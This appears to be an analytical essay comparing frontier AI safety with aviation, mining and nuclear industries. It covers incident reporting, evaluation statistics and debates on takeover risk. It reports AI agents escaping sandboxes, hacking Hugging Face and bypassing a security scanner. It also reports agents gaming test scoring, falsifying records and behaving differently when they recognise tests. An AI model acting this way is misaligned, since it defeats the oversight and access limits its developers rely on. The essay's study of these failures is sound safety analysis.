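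Public databases of AI incidents depend on press coverage, so they can't reveal an event before a developer, victim or journalist does. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare break-in as incident 1707, based on five reports. Its founder, Sean McGregor, modeled it on aviation's accident databases. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it could have. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the July attack as an incident.

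On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The channel would connect governments, so the information shared would depend on what each government learns from its own companies. The first announcements did not include a public list of reportable events or a deadline.

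Outside evaluators can find incidents that a company has missed or would rather not report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to let such evaluators work inside his company, and Altman promised to do the same. OpenAI has since announced a pilot with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Inc. Russia reports that the groups will have access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models sabotage their developers' work or hide bad behaviour. It can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

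### Proposals borrowed from other industries

METR is among those who have proposed going further. It wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the behaviour came from particular training runs. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower first inquiry to publish the basic facts sooner, much as aviation investigators do with preliminary reports.

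A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation while restricting it. The commenter wants something closer to the NTSB, a neutral body with full access and control over what it publishes. If companies won't agree, the commenter wants legislators to require such investigations above a set level of severity. A legal threshold would settle in advance whether outside investigators are brought in and what they can examine, both of which OpenAI decided for itself in July.

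OpenAI's staff reporting procedure is closer to aviation's ASAP than to ASRS, because employees report to their own company. But the FAA sits on each airline's ASAP committee, while OpenAI's cases go only to its own teams. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, would start from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which gives each flaw a standard entry. He told IT Brew that the comparison is imperfect, and that companies may often need to warn users of affected software before going public. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome compulsory reporting.

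## Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

Frontier AI partly meets six of the eight conditions that helped accident rates fall in other industries, and fails the other two, known exposure and stable designs. Coal mining met both of those even when over 2,000 miners were dying each year. As with the other industries, the ratings below are judgements, here based mainly on the incidents of 2026 and the response to them.

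| Condition | Frontier AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and industry survive failures | Partly met | They have survived every incident so far but might not survive the worst kind |
| Frequent precursors that resemble the disaster | Partly met | Incidents are frequent, but researchers dispute how far they resemble the worst kind |
| Known exposure | Unmet | No developer appears to publish incidents per agent-hour |
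| Stable designs | Unmet | Developers replace models within months |
| Independent investigators | Partly met | Outsiders have investigated on terms that the developer set |
| Protected reporting and pooled data | Partly met | The law protects some employees, and companies share data voluntarily |
| Someone obliged to act | Partly met | Laws require reports but mostly leave the remedy to the developer |
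| Accidents costly to those in charge | Partly met | Pauses and a lawsuit were costly, but OpenAI chose most of the pauses itself |

The Space Shuttle had a stable design and a known number of flights, but it received little outside scrutiny before its accidents. AI companies now get more scrutiny than NASA did then, but outsiders can't calculate how often their systems fail.

### Reporting and the duty to act

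California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies at least partly on incidents that OpenAI found itself, gives other companies a reason to search less thoroughly for their own incidents. But aviation's protection for people who report their own mistakes has never covered accidents or crimes, and a regulator could reasonably treat a break-in at a government website as one of those. Protection matters more for the many small events that harm nobody.

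The duty to act is weaker, because the laws on AI incidents mainly require reports. Coal mining was in a similar position after 1941, when federal inspectors could enter mines but could not make owners change them. Congress did not pass a law with strong enforcement until 1969.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that political institutions move too slowly for AI. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At that pace, a law that took 28 years would arrive many generations of models too late. But regulators who already have the power to act can be quick. The FAA took the dangerous stretch of Route 4 off its charts 44 days after the Washington collision. Slow legislatures are therefore a reason to give a regulator general powers in advance.

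Commercial pressure may not fill the gap. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. He concludes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. Customers punish failures they notice, but a model that would behave badly only in rare circumstances costs its developer nothing until those circumstances arise, much as a roof fall that hit nobody cost a mine owner little before 1969.

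### Exposure growing faster than the rate falls

Suppose that incidents per agent-hour halve every year. Airlines and coal mines improved much more slowly. The risk of flying took about nine years to halve, and the death rate in coal mining took nearly six even in its best decade. Suppose also that agent-hours grow tenfold each year, which is only an assumption because developers don't publish the real rate.

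| Year | Agent-hours | Incidents per million hours | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 million | 50 | 500 |
| 3 | 100 million | 25 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 1 billion | 12.5 | 12,500 |

If incidents per agent-hour halve yearly while agent-hours grow tenfold, the number of incidents rises fivefold each year. Cumulative hours also grow about tenfold a year, so incidents per agent-hour follow an experience curve with b = ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 and a learning rate of about 19%. To keep the number of incidents level, incidents per agent-hour would have to fall tenfold every year. The 39-fold improvement in flying safety since 1968–77 would offset about 19 months of such growth.

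More incidents are not always a sign of failure, because agents presumably do useful work in the extra hours, and the added use also reveals rare faults sooner, as frequent launches do for Falcon 9. Someone deciding whether to use an agent should care mostly about the number of incidents per hour. But the organizations that agents might break into care about the total number, since they bear the risk whether or not they use the agents.

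### Models that change and copies that fail together

A new rocket design restarts the experience curve, and AI developers change designs much more often than rocket companies do. OpenAI published a study of its GPT-5.4 model in June 2026, was training Astra by August, and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

One advantage AI developers have over rocket companies is that they can accumulate exposure very quickly. If 100,000 copies of a model run at once, they complete a million agent-hours in ten hours. By the 3/n rule, a million independent hours without an accident would show that the accident rate is below about three per million hours.

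However, copies of one model are not independent. They share the same weights and so the same faults, and they often work in similar conditions. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a group of correlated ones is worth with

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 10. A thousand copies that each finish a task safely would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%, compared with 0.3% if they were independent. The formula is only a rough guide for rare events, but it shows how little a large clean record may prove.

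Shared faults also weaken safeguards. If a developer uses one copy of a model to check another, both may miss the same problem, just as one flood can disable two backup pumps. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a single test produced hundreds of failures at once.

The best reply is that a fix also reaches every copy of a model at once. Airlines have to install new equipment one aircraft at a time, whereas OpenAI shut down nearly all work on the models behind the attack within three days of telling Hugging Face. But a developer can do this only while it controls the model. Anyone can keep running an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, after its developer finds a fault.

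### Tests that models recognise

A mine roof is no less likely to fall because an inspector is testing it. A model may behave better if it recognises a test, in which case the near misses that testers observe will undercount the real ones. If a model misbehaves on a share p of real tasks, recognises a share q of tests and always behaves well on those, testers will see

observed rate = (1 − q)·p

If a model would fail 1% of tasks but recognises 90% of tests and avoids failing those, evaluators see one failure in 1,000 tasks instead of ten. To correct the figure, they would have to know what share of tests the model recognises, and its outputs may not show every case.

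OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measures how often models detect that they are being evaluated, both in real use and in two kinds of test. The rate in traditional tests, which the researchers say often visibly have "stage lights", did not match the rate in real use. When the researchers instead replayed past conversations with a new model before its release, the rate was similar to that in real use.

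The replays also helped to predict misbehaviour. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5 with GPT-5.4, they correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. In 8 of 11 cases, they gave a more accurate estimate of the new rate than the previous rate would have. But the rate had changed a lot in these cases, so the previous rate was bound to be a poor estimate.

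Agents are the hardest case for this method because researchers have to recreate the files, network services and results of earlier steps that an agent's behaviour depends on. Most of the serious incidents of 2026 involved agents.

AI agents can also behave worse when they recognise a test. METR found that the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, a motive they would not have had in ordinary use. Test results can therefore be too high or too low, and the direction of the error may differ between tests.

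Airlines have a milder version of the problem, because pilots may fly more carefully with an examiner on board. They dealt with it by recording every ordinary flight. AI developers can also monitor real use. A model that behaves well only because it is monitored is still safe while the monitoring works, but its good record would not be evidence of how it would behave unmonitored.

### The argument that there is no second chance

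In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people have no biological or cultural mechanisms for managing the risk of existential disasters, which he defines as ones that permanently harm the course of human civilisation. He argues that attitudes to danger developed through trial and error with disasters that left survivors, such as Chernobyl and the gas leak at Bhopal, in India.

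In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments that don't kill everyone, which means experiments on weaker AI. A weaker AI that reasons correctly will know that it couldn't win, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could. Similarly, if someone repays a ten-dollar loan, that doesn't show that you can trust them with a billion dollars.

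Two of his examples are space probes. Viking 1 landed on Mars in the 1970s, and its engineers could correct mistakes after launch by sending software updates from Earth. In 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Mars Observer was lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked and built up over 11 months in space, which nobody could fully reproduce on the ground.

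Yudkowsky claims that people may not learn enough from weaker AI, not that they can learn nothing from it, as NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost this one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that nothing about the problem would be impossible with 100 years and unlimited retries. American coal mining had close to that much time and that many chances to retry.

Yudkowsky's critics point out that an AI would also have only one try at a takeover, since a failed attempt would warn people. One commenter on his post replies that both sides in a war have one chance, and one of them usually wins. The commenter also doubts that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent the next one. Aviation gives this doubt some support, since the FAA did not move Route 4 in response to the near collision at DCA in 2013.

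Another commenter adds that getting the first dangerous system right is not enough, because more will follow. If people keep building them and the risks are independent, the chance of disaster from the nth system has to fall faster than 1/n. Otherwise a disaster becomes certain in the long run. Suppose that the risk is 1% for the first system and then follows an experience curve, so that the nth carries a risk of 0.01·n^(−b):

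| b | Learning rate | Risk over 100 systems | Over 1,000 | Over a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 20% | 28% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

A learning rate of 20% would be respectable in an industry that survives its accidents, but it is far too slow for superintelligence. However, the risks from successive systems may not be independent, since a safe superintelligence might help make later ones safe. People could also stop building them.

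### Whether small failures resemble the large one

Christiano agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but disputes that they can learn little beforehand. He argues that researchers can already study deception in weaker systems, and that developers train models continuously as capabilities grow, so no model has to go from safe tests to dangerous power in one huge leap. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks the lack of a second chance makes the problem much harder for institutions, which can carry on without solving it, but adds less difficulty for scientists.

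In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough. AI developers would need such situations too, and these may not exist if an AI is actively trying to mislead its testers.

In a comment quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Sam Marks hopes that AI systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it. The incidents of 2026 partly support this hope, since agents falsified some of their records and investigators caught them. But investigators can count only the deception they find, as with the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so the incidents show that clumsy deception comes early but not that people catch most of it.

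Carlsmith also considers cases in which no single AI could take over, but several might coordinate or many might seek power separately. People could deal with one separate attempt before the next began if they were six months apart, but might not have time if they were a few days apart. A war or one AI's visible attempt to seize power could prompt many AIs to act at about the same time. Current response times are not reassuring, since developers have often taken weeks or months to disclose an incident.

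Much of this disagreement is about how much the lessons from weaker AI will carry over to stronger AI, which nobody in the debate can measure. In other industries, how much small events teach about major accidents has varied with the hazard. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was an almost exact rehearsal for Three Mile Island, but no small event at Fukushima resembled the tsunami.

### Iterative deployment

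OpenAI's approach is to release systems gradually and learn from each one. In its safety standards, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, OpenAI calls this a key part of its safety strategy because it lets the company make improvements before releasing more powerful models.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one round of this process. The company gave some staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught. It got out of its sandbox to publish results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only internally, and it found a way past a security scanner. Earlier models usually gave up at such barriers.

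OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

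This closely resembles the process Duane studied in 1962, in which engineers found a fault, changed the design and tested again. It also has a weakness that nuclear analysts would recognise. One of the misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop in one part of the system. A precursor analyst would score the event by the chance that the command would have worked. The low rating may still be right, because the damage would have been confined to that part of the system, but it should not depend on the time-out.

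OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day it told Hugging Face about the attack. In it, OpenAI reports no serious evasion of safeguards since restoring access. That could be accurate despite the attack, because the account covers staff use of one model, while the attack came from a test in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. But OpenAI already knew that persistent models look for ways out of a sandbox, and this did not prevent the attack.

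Anthropic's pauses in 2026 followed the same pattern of stopping, changing safeguards and restarting. Gradual release is a good way to learn from failures that a company can see and interrupt, but it depends on the company being able to pause or withdraw the model, just as the Viking engineers depended on the antenna.

### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities. In a later presentation, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects would take decades. On catastrophic risks, he said, "We have work to do but we're on track."

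Their main remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that resilience does not depend on slow adoption. Companies need time to build products and reorganise work around AI, which slows its effect on jobs. But criminals don't need to reorganise, so the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

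Kapoor and Narayanan take their evidence from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early years of the internet were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk from AI now.

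Kapoor and Narayanan are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI is different because its capabilities can surprise even its developers. He would let governments stop companies from releasing dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain only a few months, because rivals and open-weight models catch up quickly. Governments would then need ever more intrusive controls, and the defence could fail if someone found a cheaper way to train models.

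Unlike learning from near misses, resilience can work even against a failure that nobody predicted. The containment building at Three Mile Island held in the radioactivity regardless of what the operators had misunderstood. For superintelligence, Carlsmith similarly recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over.

The case for relying on slow adoption is weaker. Banks have limited their agents after other companies' incidents, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing, in which it launched tens of thousands of agents without waiting for customers to adopt them.

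Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on all three. Their remedy therefore depends on someone being obliged to act, a condition that frontier AI only partly meets.

### Which failures look industrial

| Failure | Do smaller versions come first? | Can people recover and try again? | Closest industrial case |
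|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a system without permission | Yes, often | Yes | Airline crews' errors |
| Criminals use AI to attack computers | Yes | Usually | Attacks on aircraft |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Not necessarily | Not from the worst cases | Severe nuclear accidents |
| Copies of one model fail together in essential services | Sometimes | Depends on the backups | Fukushima |
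| An AI hides its aims until it can overpower people | Disputed | No | None |

Unauthorised access is the AI failure that most clearly fits these conditions. It happens often, the small cases resemble the large ones, and developers hold the records needed to calculate a rate. If companies published their exposure data and a regulator could order fixes, nothing about this kind of failure would prevent the steady improvement that airlines achieved.

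Misuse differs from accidents such as mine roof collapses because attackers adapt to defences. Safety can still improve, as it did in aviation, where Barnett's figures include deliberate attacks and still show a falling risk. Biological weapons are harder because one success could be catastrophic, so a defence based on learning from attacks would be reckless. But an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan would tighten controls at these steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products. Such measures resemble the independent safeguards at a nuclear plant and work whether or not the attacker used AI.

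The last row of the table depends partly on what failed alignment looks like. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes that a misaligned AI might cheat on tests or pursue its goals ineptly without trying to seize power. People could survive failures like these and learn from them. The July attack looks more like cheating than a bid for power. That is mildly reassuring about today's models but weak evidence about future ones, particularly if they can hide their aims.

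If smaller failures don't reveal a hazard, people have to find it by analysis, which can also be ignored. Another commenter on the post says, without giving a source, that at least two people had calculated before 1986 how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. According to the commenter, the authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and relied on a rule against operating in those conditions, but the control room didn't display the number operators needed to follow the rule.
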